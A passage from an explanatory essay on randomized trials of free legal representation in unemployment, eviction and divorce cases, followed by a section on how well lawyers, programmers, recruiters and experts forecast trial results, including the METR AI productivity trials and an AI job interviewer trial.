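A 2006 study of Boston-area unemployment appeals made this kind of comparison and found that claimants with representation won 19 to 24 percentage points more often than those without. Such a gap could arise even if lawyers made no difference. Suppose 40 of 100 claimants are persistent enough to find a lawyer, and 85% of them would win with or without one. Of the 60 without a lawyer, 63% win. The overall win rate is 72%, about the same as in the trial's control group, and lawyers appear to raise the win rate by 22 points.

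Statisticians call this a selection effect because the process that determines who gets a lawyer also sorts people by their chance of winning. Clients, lawyers and judges all contribute to it. Seven studies of juvenile courts found that children with lawyers were more likely to be locked up or removed from their homes, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as the offense and the child's record. Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that lawyers did this much harm. More likely, judges appointed lawyers in cases where they already expected a severe outcome, since the law required a lawyer before a court could lock a child up for long.

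Researchers often try to remove selection effects by adjusting for differences between the groups, but they can adjust only for what they have measured. Court files seldom record how persistent or articulate someone is, or what a school has told the judge about a child.

The 2006 study also counted only cases that reached a hearing. If lawyers persuade people with weak cases to withdraw, their remaining clients will win more often at hearings even if the lawyers make no difference there. About half of the earlier studies that Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed reported no measure of statistical uncertainty.

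The Harvard trial still did not disprove the 2006 result. Its estimate for actual representation runs up to 23 points, which overlaps with the earlier figure. The reason to distrust the 2006 study is its method, which would be a problem even without the trial.

### Why the offer may have changed little

Greiner and Pattanayak consider three explanations the most plausible. The first is that the people who phoned the Bureau were already likely to win. Claimants in the control group won 65% of the appeals they brought, compared with 47% across Massachusetts, and 83% of the appeals employers brought, compared with 75% statewide. The comparison is rough because the statewide figures cover other regions and other kinds of dispute. Some of the gap could also be due to the representation that many of the control group found. Still, the researchers suspect that self-selection played a substantial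 part.

The second explanation is that the state already did much of a lawyer's job. The third is that the issues were simple enough for most people to handle. The Bureau's cases rarely needed expert testimony, and a few weeks was generally enough time to prepare a case.

If the Bureau was reaching the wrong people, it could look for claimants who would never have phoned. If the tribunal was easy to use without a lawyer, the Bureau might do more good in another kind of case. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone in it had phoned the Bureau and gone through the same system.

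In *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice*, Selbin, Charn and colleagues (2012) add that lawyers may have helped make the tribunal so accessible. Boston's employment lawyers had represented large numbers of claimants and pressed for better procedures over several decades. If that pressure worked, it helped people in both groups, so the trial could not have detected its effect. Nobody has tested this idea, but it is a good reason not to assume that the tribunal would stay as fair if the lawyers left.

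None of the three explanations involves bad lawyering. Greiner and Pattanayak rejected poor work as an explanation for the result, though their evidence was the Bureau's reputation and their own observations. Blind ratings of the files would have strengthened their argument.

### Objections and replies

Many legal aid lawyers reacted badly to the study. According to Selbin and colleagues, who had spent most of their careers in the same field, some feared politicians would use it to attack legal aid funding. Others thought research took time and money away from clients, or had ethical objections to a lottery.

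Litigation and Trial's *Are Legal Aid Services Clinic Lawyers Really Worse Than No Lawyers* (2011), a law blog post, calls the trial's small sample a problem and warns that randomized trials are easy to misread because they look simple. Greiner and Pattanayak replied that a large effect would probably have shown up. They also pointed out that their interval includes both gains and losses, so a reader who believes in a 9-point gain because it falls within the interval should take a 6-point loss about as seriously.

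Another objection is that too many people in the control group had lawyers for the trial to be a fair test. Greiner and Pattanayak replied that the contrast between the groups was enough to reveal the delay, so it should also have revealed any large effect on wins. This only partly answers the objection, because with a 51-point difference in representation, a 10-point benefit from having a representative would appear as a 5-point effect of the offer, about what the trial observed. GiveWell sees the control group's access to other help as part of the finding. A donor to the Bureau wants to know what the Bureau adds, and it adds less if other organizations would have taken many of the same clients.

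Critics also objected that the trial tested students instead of experienced lawyers. Greiner and Pattanayak conceded that a veteran specialist might have done better, but said very few lawyers specialized in these appeals because the fees were low. The students were probably among the best representatives a claimant could realistically get.

The researchers largely agreed that the study was narrow, since it covered one clinic and one kind of case. They warned against concluding that free legal help is a waste of money, or even that offers of representation make no difference in Massachusetts unemployment appeals, because another service might reach claimants who need it more. They thought it equally mistaken to treat the result as relevant only to Harvard, because many other legal aid offices also wait for clients to call.

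The trial measured only who won and how long the case took. Selbin and colleagues suggested that a lawyer might also spare a claimant stress or make a loss easier to accept, while people who represent themselves might gain confidence. Greiner and Pattanayak agreed that such effects matter and argued that trials can measure most of them. They were planning a study that would ask people, after the hearing but before they learned the result, how fair the process had been.

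They thought the most important limitation was that a trial of individual cases can't measure changes to the system as a whole. One of the 78 offered cases produced such a change. The claimant had been receiving unemployment benefits, took a seasonal part-time job and lost it through some fault of their own. The state had reduced the benefits to reflect the part-time wages, and its rules would have kept them reduced indefinitely. The Bureau appealed and then went to court, and the agency agreed to change its rules so that the reduction would end when the seasonal job was due to end. The new rule could help any worker in the same position, but the trial's results included it only as one case out of 207.

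## Trials of lawyers in eviction and other cases

The Harvard trial covered only one tribunal, but trials in other courts give a rough idea of how much the setting matters. Some found no detectable benefit from a lawyer, but one found a fivefold increase in the share of people who got what they went to court for.

### Early trials in juvenile and housing courts

In a study published in 1972, Stapleton and Teitelbaum randomly offered lawyers to children facing delinquency proceedings in two cities, which they called Gotham and Zenith. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports that the offer made no discernible difference in Gotham. In Zenith, 40% of the children offered a lawyer were found delinquent, compared with 56% of the others.

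Stapleton and Teitelbaum considered several explanations and settled on the courts themselves. Gotham's hearings were informal and centered on the judge, who could discourage a lawyer from insisting on a child's right to stay silent or to confront witnesses. Lawyers there had little chance to fight a case the way lawyers usually do. This explanation rests on observing only two courts, but it resembles one account of the Harvard result, that a representative has less to add when the judge is active.

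In 1993 and 1994, Seron and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of lawyers for tenants in New York City's housing court. They reported in 2001 that tenants who were offered lawyers did clearly better than those who were not, although their cases took longer. For a decade, this trial was the main experimental evidence that lawyers prevent evictions.

### Two eviction trials in Massachusetts

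By then many legal aid offices were giving most of their clients unbundled assistance, meaning limited help such as advice or a lawyer for one day. A Boston Bar Association task force wanted to know when a tenant needs full representation instead. It asked experienced housing lawyers and judges, and settled on three kinds of case: those involving a disability, those involving an alleged crime, and those in which the tenant risked a serious injustice without a lawyer. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy then turned two pilot programs into randomized trials, one mainly in a specialist Housing Court north of Boston and the other in a general District Court. They published the District Court results in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013).

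| | District Court | Housing Court |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the trial | 129 | 184 |
| Kept their home, offered full representation | about two-thirds | 33% |
| Kept their home, control group | about one-third | 34% |
| Average saving, offered full representation | 9.4 months' rent | 1.8 months' rent |
| Average saving, control group | 1.9 months' rent | 1.6 months' rent |

The savings cover only cases in which money was a central issue. In the Housing Court, they are the difference between what the landlord claimed, including rent that fell due during the case, and what the tenant ended up owing. On average, tenants offered a lawyer there owed 1.8 months' rent less than the full claim.

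Everyone in the Housing Court trial first attended a class on eviction or met a lawyer, and those already in court had help with their forms. The 85 tenants in the treated group were then offered full representation. The 99 in the control group could use a lawyer for the day, who would negotiate for them in the hallway and in mediation but would not file motions or speak in court. The treated group received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time per case, and the control group about 1.7.

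The researchers had expected the extra hours to help more people keep their homes. Their statistical models put the effect of the offer between about -9 and +9 percentage points. A plain comparison of two groups this size gives a wider range, roughly 14 points either way, so a moderate benefit is possible. But they would very likely have detected an effect as large as the one in the District Court study, where the offer roughly doubled the share of tenants who kept their homes.

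### Why the two courts differed

The lawyer for the day does not seem to explain why full representation made so little difference in the Housing Court. If one-day help had been nearly as good, the Housing Court's control group should have kept their homes more often than the District Court's, which seems to have had less help. The District Court's control group got assistance with forms, but J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* describes it as having no offer of unbundled services. In both courts, about one-third of the control group kept their homes, while results differed greatly between the tenants offered full representation. Only 56% of the control group whose cases reached the Housing Court used the lawyer for the day.

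In the Harvard trial, 72% of the control group won, which left little room for improvement. There was more room in the Housing Court trial, where about two-thirds of the control group lost their homes. Either few of those cases were winnable, or the lawyers did not win the ones that were.

The court's procedure may have limited the lawyers' effect. Almost every case went to a session with a court employee called a housing specialist before reaching the judge. The specialist investigated the facts, explained the law, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Greiner and colleagues put "mediation" in quotation marks when describing these sessions because they knew of few mediators with so much authority. The court heard evidence in only 7 of the 137 cases that reached it. According to slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, mediation was rare in the District Court, and the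 parties went straight to negotiating in the hallway. A tenant has more to gain from a lawyer when the alternative is negotiating alone with the landlord's lawyer than when a forceful official is already steering the case toward a settlement.

The lawyers in the District Court used confrontational tactics to pressure landlords, while those in the Housing Court tried to make settlement easier. Among the cases already in court when the tenant called, the treated group filed 0.18 motions per case before judgment and the control group 0.16. The additional ten hours of lawyer time went into research, client meetings, inspections and negotiation, with almost no increase in formal pressure on the landlord. An expert reviewing the files might well have approved of this cautious approach.

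The District Court's legal aid office also sought out individual tenants early and screened their cases. The Housing Court's office waited for calls, as the Harvard students did, and its lawyers did not strictly apply the task force's criteria. The District Court's result could therefore have come partly from choosing tenants whom a lawyer could help.

Because all of these factors differed between the two trials, comparing the trials cannot show which ones mattered. The procedure and the lawyers' style may not be separate causes, since a court that pushes every case toward settlement gives lawyers little reason to fight. Screening is the easiest factor to test, because an office could run the lottery on cases that meet its criteria and on cases that don't, then compare the effects.

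### Lawyers for tenants in Memphis

A larger trial in Memphis, Tennessee, compared lawyers with almost no legal help. Caspi and Rafkin (2024) report in *Legal Assistance for Evictions* that 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants in the county have a lawyer in eviction cases. Starting in March 2022, a local nonprofit, The Works, used lotteries to offer free lawyers to 307 tenants who already had a court case against them. The 833 tenants in the control group got an email with basic information about their rights.

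Tennessee law gave the lawyers few arguments to make. A tenant there can be evicted over any amount of unpaid rent, and can cite a landlord's failure to make repairs only if the tenant gave notice before withholding rent. In New York, a tenant can also argue that the landlord is overcharging or is claiming a debt that is too old.

The main outcome was an eviction judgment, the court order that entitles a landlord to have the sheriff remove the tenant. Within 180 days, 61% of the control group had one. The offer lowered that rate by 13.9 percentage points and raised the share of tenants with a lawyer from the program by 61 points. The same division as in the Harvard trial gives the effect of actually having the lawyer:

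13.9 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 23 percentage points

Caspi and Rafkin's own estimate, which uses separately chosen statistical adjustments, is 22.5 points. Having a lawyer also reduced the average amount courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, or about half.

Specialist experience seems to have made only a modest difference. Two specialist staff lawyers handled most of the cases. The rest went to 14 outside lawyers who usually worked in fields such as wills or injury claims and had received brief training. The specialists' clients avoided judgments somewhat more often, but the gap could have been due to chance, and the lottery did not assign tenants to particular lawyers.

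### When the rent money ran out

For the first ten months of the trial, the lawyers could also get rental assistance for their clients. A $100 million pandemic program paid tenants' overdue rent and usually at least one month of future rent. The average payment was about $4,000, according to Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a podcast interview with Caspi and Rafkin. A lawyer could offer the landlord faster payment in return for dropping the case. The program made its last payments at the end of 2022, but the trial continued.

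| Period | Control group with a judgment within 180 days | Reduction from having a lawyer (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 61% | 22.5 | 13 to 32 |
| Rental assistance available | 57% | 37 | 23 to 50 |
| After it ended | about 73% | 8 | −6 to 22 |

The intervals come from the standard errors that Caspi and Rafkin report. The last interval includes zero, so the lawyers may have made no difference by 180 days, but it also includes a reduction of 20 points. The evidence that the effect shrank is stronger, because the difference between the two periods is 28.7 points, with an interval of about 10 to 48.

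Lawyers could still slow cases down after the money ran out. They reduced judgments within 30 days by 18.6 percentage points and extended tenants' time in their homes by an estimated 21 days, though that second estimate is uncertain. They asked for postponements about as often as before. An expert scoring their court work might have given similar marks in both years, even though their effect on evictions fell by about three-quarters.

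In the 2026 interview, Caspi gave updated figures from a later draft. While assistance was available, 63% of tenants without an offer had a judgment within 180 days, compared with 20% of those who had a lawyer. In the second half, the two groups had indistinguishable judgment rates at 180 days.

### Evidence that the money mattered

Although a lottery determined who was offered a lawyer, the end date of the rent program was not randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time, such as the mix of tenants or how strict the judges were. Caspi and Rafkin had at least planned the comparison in advance. Shortly before the payments stopped, they filed an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trial plans, saying they might split the sample by access to rental assistance.

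They first checked whether lawyers helped tenants get the money. Having one raised the chance of receiving rental assistance by 23.8 points. They then asked how much of the lawyers' effect on evictions passed through that assistance, using a method called mediation analysis. It compares the effect of an offer before and after the researchers adjust for who received the money. In the first period, the offer reduced judgments by 21 points without the adjustment and by 14 points with it. After the program ended, the offer reduced them by only 4 points. The share of the drop that rental assistance explains is therefore:

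(21 − 14) ÷ (21 − 4) ≈ 41%

In the 2024 paper, more flexible versions of the adjustment raised the explained share of the drop to as much as 72%. In the interview about the later draft, Rafkin put that share at about 50%.

The calculation assumes that, once the researchers account for the offer and the other factors they measured, tenants who got the money were no more likely than those who didn't to avoid eviction for other reasons. That is doubtful, because landlords and tenants often had to work together on the application. Rafkin said that outside the trial, tenants on good terms with their landlords seemed more likely to complete the process. These tenants may also have found it easier to avoid eviction without a lawyer or a payment.

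To get around this problem, the researchers used the program's backlogs. Some tenants applied for a lawyer in weeks when few people were getting rental assistance, and others applied in weeks when more were. If the timing was luck, comparing these tenants is a fairer test of what the money did. By this method, rental assistance accounted for at least as much of the lawyers' effect, but the estimate could be wrong if evictions were also changing over those weeks. The groups of tenants whom lawyers helped most to get assistance were also the groups in which lawyers prevented the most judgments. As Rafkin said in the interview, none of these checks is as reliable as the lottery, but together they make a convincing case that the money explains part of the lawyers' effect.

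These findings partly support *Lawyers Aren't Rent* (Brodie and Bowman, 2023), which argues that most low-income tenants facing eviction need rent money more than a lawyer. But Caspi and Rafkin cite other research in which rental assistance alone had little effect on evictions. In Memphis, lawyers may have made the money more useful by delaying the case until it arrived and by convincing the landlord that it was coming. The program offered about 200 tenants a counselor who could coach them but did not go to court or contact landlords. Caspi said counseling was not enough to reproduce the lawyers' results. The comparison is weak because many of these tenants heard from the program long after their cases were over.

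Caspi and Rafkin also looked for the same pattern in earlier trials. New York's lawyers in the 1990s could also negotiate for emergency rent money. The researchers estimate that access to such funds explains a little over half the variation between studies, but with so few trials, many other differences between cities could explain the results equally well. The contrast within Memphis is better evidence because the city, the law and the program stayed largely the same.

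### Counting dismissed cases

The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Memphis tenant rep pilot keeps more than 1/3 of tenants in homes* (2025) reports that 127 of the 337 tenants with lawyers in the Memphis program (38%) had their cases dismissed or dropped. But 32% of the control group in the program's trial got the same result without a program lawyer, so crediting the lawyers with all 127 cases would greatly overstate their effect. Subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't give the true effect either, because the two figures cover different groups of tenants. In the trial, having a lawyer raised the share of dropped or settled cases by an estimated 17 percentage points.

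A dropped case doesn't always mean that the tenant stayed, since some tenants agree to leave in return. Caspi and Rafkin surveyed tenants at least four months after they applied and reached 439. About 66% of respondents had lost their homes, including 24% who left without a court judgment. Lawyers had no clear effect on whether tenants in the survey moved or paid their landlords. But only 39% responded, and tenants offered a lawyer were more likely to respond than the control group, so the survey results lack the protection from bias that randomization gives the court records.

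### What tenants would give up for a lawyer

The program might seem a poor use of funds if lawyers did little to prevent evictions after the rent money ended. To test this, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants in that period to choose between a free lawyer and cash amounts from $100 to $1,000. A small number of tenants, selected at random, received whichever option they had picked.

The tenants, whose income averaged about $1,400 a month, valued a lawyer at $691 on average, and 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000. The $691 average could well be too low, because it was calculated as if everyone who turned down $1,000 valued a lawyer at $1,050.

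The researchers then put a dollar value on the measured benefit. They took the small reduction in evictions, used earlier research on how eviction affects earnings, and estimated a gain of $75 per tenant over two years. After savings on other public services, each lawyer cost about $260. Dividing the benefit by that cost gives two very different assessments of the same program:

- Using the estimated earnings: 75 ÷ 260 ≈ 0.3
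- Using the tenants' own valuation: 691 ÷ 260 ≈ 2.7

Each dollar spent produces about 30 cents of benefit for tenants by the first calculation and $2.70 by the second. The second figure would make lawyers a better use of the money than cash payments of the same value. Neither figure counts losses to landlords.

Several checks suggest that tenants understood the choice. When they made similar choices about an iPad, they valued it at only $108 on average, so they weren't simply turning down cash. They were optimistic about lawyers, expecting them to lower the rate of judgments by about 22 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for this optimism and for inattention, tenants still valued a lawyer at more than $600, though the adjustment relies on only two questions about their beliefs.

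Some of the benefits tenants wanted from a lawyer don't appear in court records. When the researchers asked what a lawyer would do for them, 63% mentioned reducing stress, 56% mentioned negotiating with the landlord and 39% mentioned fighting the eviction. One tenant who used a wheelchair expected to be evicted with or without a lawyer. The delays his lawyer obtained gave him time to find an accessible apartment and avoid homelessness, and he said he would rather have had the lawyer than $1,000. In the trial's main results, an eviction judgment against someone like him would count the same as any other.

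Tenants chose before they had a lawyer, so the $691 reflects the benefits they hoped for, not the ones they got. It is also odd that so many turned down $1,000, since they could have hired a lawyer for their case for a few hundred dollars and kept the rest. They may not have known how to find a lawyer or whether to trust one. Tenants who showed more trust in the program's lawyers in an experimental game with real money also valued a lawyer more. The best way to find out whether lawyers reduce stress would be to ask both groups about their stress during and after their cases.

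A trial with 307 offers also can't show what happens when a whole city guarantees lawyers to tenants. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) studied New York's program as it spread across the city and found that listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years. If landlords raise rents to cover the cost of slower evictions, tenants who never go to court pay part of it. Such studies have no lottery, so they need a fair comparison. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026) compares changes in that city with changes in neighboring towns and finds that the program reduced eviction judgments. Caspi and Rafkin warn that in this kind of design, landlords and tenants in nearby places may also change their behavior.

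### Divorce in Philadelphia

The largest effect comes from cases with almost nothing to dispute. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab studied 311 low-income people seeking a divorce in Philadelphia, where a legal service could find volunteer lawyers for only about 25% of those who asked (Harvard Law School, *Breaking up is hard to do*). The service tried to find a lawyer for each person in the treated group. It referred the control group to self-help materials or cheaper lawyers and offered to answer questions by phone (Degnan, Ferriss et al., 2018, *Trapped in Marriage*).

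*Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021) reports that after three years, 46% of the treated group had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group never filed. After 18 months, 54.1% of the treated group and 13.9% of the control group had a divorce case on record, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Philadelphia divorce study finds representation makes big difference* (2018).

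Few of these divorces raised any question for a judge to decide. The obstacles were waiting periods, offices with short opening hours, and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or a typewriter. The researchers therefore treated the gap between the groups as a measure of how hard the court was to use without a lawyer.

The Massachusetts unemployment appeals were also fairly simple, but officials did much of the work, so most people could win without a lawyer. In Philadelphia, people seeking a divorce had to complete most of the process themselves. Lawyers there made a much larger difference by getting routine papers filed, although a panel of experts comparing the legal work might have been more impressed by the unemployment cases, with their witness interviews and legal memoranda.

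## What experts predicted and what trials found

A lawyer who reads an appeal file and calls it excellent is rating the work. If the lawyer adds that the claimant will win, that is a forecast, which can be checked against the result of the hearing. Saying that the file will make the difference is a bolder forecast, because it compares the claimant's outcome with the file to the outcome without it, Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody can observe both for one claimant. Made about many claimants, it becomes a forecast of an average effect, which a trial can refute.

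An expert rating work for GDPval who prefers a model's report to a professional's has not predicted how the report will affect its reader. But many people will take "as good as a lawyer's work" to mean "will help people as much as a lawyer would". Even if that is true, the size of the benefit still depends on how much a lawyer would have helped, which ranged from no detectable benefit to a fivefold increase in success in the trials described so far.

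### What lawyers expected

Greiner and Pattanayak wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody before their trial had believed that an offer of representation could be bad for a client in any setting. They were thinking of claimants who waited longer for benefits they would have won anyway. Their footnotes contain a partial exception. In 1989, when the American Bar Association wanted the US Department of Labor to run a pilot program of representation in unemployment appeals, the department worried that lawyers would slow the cases down without changing who won, which is close to what the Harvard trial found two decades later.

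Neither the usual optimism nor the department's worry was expressed as a number. Few legal trials recorded forecasts in advance, so we can't tell how many lawyers expected the Bureau's offer to raise the win rate by 5 points, which would have been about right, or by 30, which would have been badly wrong. People's surprise at the results shows only that they had expected more. The Memphis eviction trial did record a forecast, but it came from tenants, who were probably too optimistic about how many eviction judgments a lawyer would prevent once the rent money had ended.

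After each intake interview, the Harvard student rated the case from 1 to 5 on its strength, the time needed to prepare it well and the client's ability to help. The Bureau had used such criteria to choose clients before it switched to a lottery. If the ratings had predicted well who would win, adding them to the analysis would have explained some of the variation between claimants and given Greiner and Pattanayak a more precise estimate. Adding them did not change the results or narrow the intervals. The researchers took this as a mild sign that a phone interview may reveal little about whether a lawyer will make a difference.

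"Mild" is the right word because the ratings could have contained some useful information without visibly sharpening the estimate. If a rating has a correlation of r with the result, adding it to the analysis shrinks a confidence interval to roughly √(1 − r²) of its former width. With a correlation of 0.3, that is √0.91, or about 95%, so an interval 22 points wide would still be 21 points wide. Case strength is also the wrong thing to rate if the aim is to find people who need a lawyer, because the strongest cases may win without one.

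Some legal aid lawyers objected that a lottery prevents them from picking the cases in which representation will change the result, which they said is part of their job. Greiner and Pattanayak doubted that lawyers could identify those cases without investing heavily in screening, but they proposed a way to test it. A lottery would split eligible clients into two groups. Lawyers would choose whom to represent in one group, and a second lottery would choose in the other. If the lawyers can identify those cases, more people in their group should win.

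In the earlier example of the hard tribunal, 30 of 100 claimants win with or without help, 20 lose either way and 50 win only with help. Suppose an office can represent 50 of the 100 and wins every case it takes where help can change the result.

| How the office fills its 50 places | Total wins per 100 claimants |
|---|---|
| Perfect judgment of who needs help | 30 + 50 = 80 |
| Lottery | 30 + 25 = 55 |
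| Strongest cases first | 30 + 20 = 50 |

An office that took the strongest cases would give 30 places to people who would have won anyway, and would do worse than the lottery. Greiner and Pattanayak said in 2012 that they were pursuing a study with this design. They noted that lawyers might fight harder for clients they had chosen themselves, in which case a higher win rate would partly reflect motivation instead of good judgment.

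### Programmers who expected AI to save time

Researchers have kept better records of forecasts about AI. The best-known example comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

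The researchers also described the trial in detail to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Trial result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

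Every group's average estimate was wrong about the direction of the effect. The programmers' second estimate is the most striking because they made it after doing the work. But each programmer had done any given task only one way, so they had no direct experience of the difference.

The same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, though they misjudged the effect of the AI. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the forecasts showed that random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group. The researchers used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, which reduced the figure to 19%. The forecasts therefore helped the trial in a way that the Harvard students' ratings did not.

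The slowdown finding is now dated. It comes from programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used tools from the first half of 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or later models. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval ranging from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

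METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to join for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. The coin toss still allowed a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but those were no longer the tasks on which AI helped most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. METR called its data "very weak evidence" about how much the savings had grown.

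Because of these problems, METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

Programmers may be able to tell where AI will help them most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial's data and estimated a 12% time saving on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This difference is only suggestive, because the trial could barely detect an effect in the full sample.

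Self-reported gains have become much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Newer models may well have produced big gains, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to accept the number without measurement. METR's staff gave lower estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work than any other subgroup. METR suspects its staff had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind.

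### Recruiters who expected AI to do worse

Experts can also expect too little from AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a trial in which PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, tested an AI voice agent as a job interviewer. The firm hires entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to the AI, 13,557 to human recruiters, and 13,396 to a group that could choose either. The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores, then decided whether to make an offer.

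The firm also asked its recruiters to predict the results, and 173 of them answered.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points (95% interval) | Recruiters expecting the AI group to do worse / the same / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) | 36% / 49% / 15% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) | – |
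| Still employed after a month | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | 48% / 39% / 13% |

Of the recruiters, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. In relative terms, the AI raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The intervals are calculated from the counts that Jabarian and Henkel report.

The survey took place after the trial had ended, so these were not forecasts in the strict sense. Most of the respondents had already reviewed interviews by the AI, and 98 of them had evaluated 82% of the trial's applicants. Their own decisions had produced the higher offer rate that so few of them predicted. Recruiters see applicants one at a time, and the difference between 9 and 10 offers per 100 applicants is hard to notice without counting.

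Whether the retention forecasts were right also depends on how the recruiters understood the question. Of the people who started work, 82% in each group were still there a month later. If the recruiters took the question to mean the share of new hires who stay, the 39% who predicted no difference were right. The 48% who expected lower retention were wrong on either reading.

That 82% is also some evidence that the extra offers did not come simply from the AI making weak applicants look better, since more of the extra hires should then have dropped out early. A later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the hired workers' productivity did not decline.

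The transcripts suggest that the AI's advantage came from more thorough interviews. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and recruiters tended to make offers after thorough interviews. Applicants rated the AI's conversations as less natural, so an expert scoring the interviews for conversational skill might have preferred the humans, even though the AI gathered more of the information recruiters needed. The AI had technical trouble in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. The results above include those failures because they compare everyone assigned to each interviewer.

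*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cautions that the trial covered one provider, one labor market and one family of jobs. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the study was complete.

### How well experts forecast experiments

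Two surprises about AI don't show that experts are generally poor forecasters, since surprising results attract the most attention. Economists have tested expert forecasts more systematically. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort online workers would put into a simple task under 15 schemes, such as payments or comparisons with other workers. The experts first saw the results of three other schemes as a guide.

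The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of as few as five experts was much more accurate than asking one. Professors with more citations were no more accurate than others, and neither were people who had written about the type of incentive in question. Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting how much effort people would make, but they ranked the schemes as well as the experts did. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

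These conditions were favorable for forecasting because the schemes differed by about a paragraph of instructions and the results didn't depend on a judge's or landlord's decisions. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large trials of policies such as psychotherapy and job skills training. When asked which of two policies would have the larger effect, individual experts were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

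Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, describe field experiments that test many approaches on one large sample and measure the same outcome for all of them. Rankings are particularly useful to researchers running such experiments. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports one in which members of the public predicted the effects of nine sets of text messages about COVID-19 boosters, after learning that 5.31% of the control group had been vaccinated. Without such a figure, a forecaster has to guess both the outcome without the treatment and how much the treatment adds. A lawyer predicting the effect of an appeals agent has the same problem, because lawyers mostly see claimants who have lawyers.

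Forecasters are better at predicting which effects will be larger than at predicting their size, which they usually overestimate. *Politicizing mask-wearing* compared the results of seven messages promoting masks with forecasts from 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople. The forecasts were correlated with the results, but all three groups overestimated the effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covered 66 projects with known results and also found that forecasters were too optimistic on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

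A team with five versions of an appeals agent could therefore reasonably ask a group of lawyers which version would win the most appeals, but asking how many appeals the best version would win would be much riskier. Lowering the lawyers' estimate to correct for optimism would be sensible on average, but the same correction would have made the recruiters' forecasts even worse.

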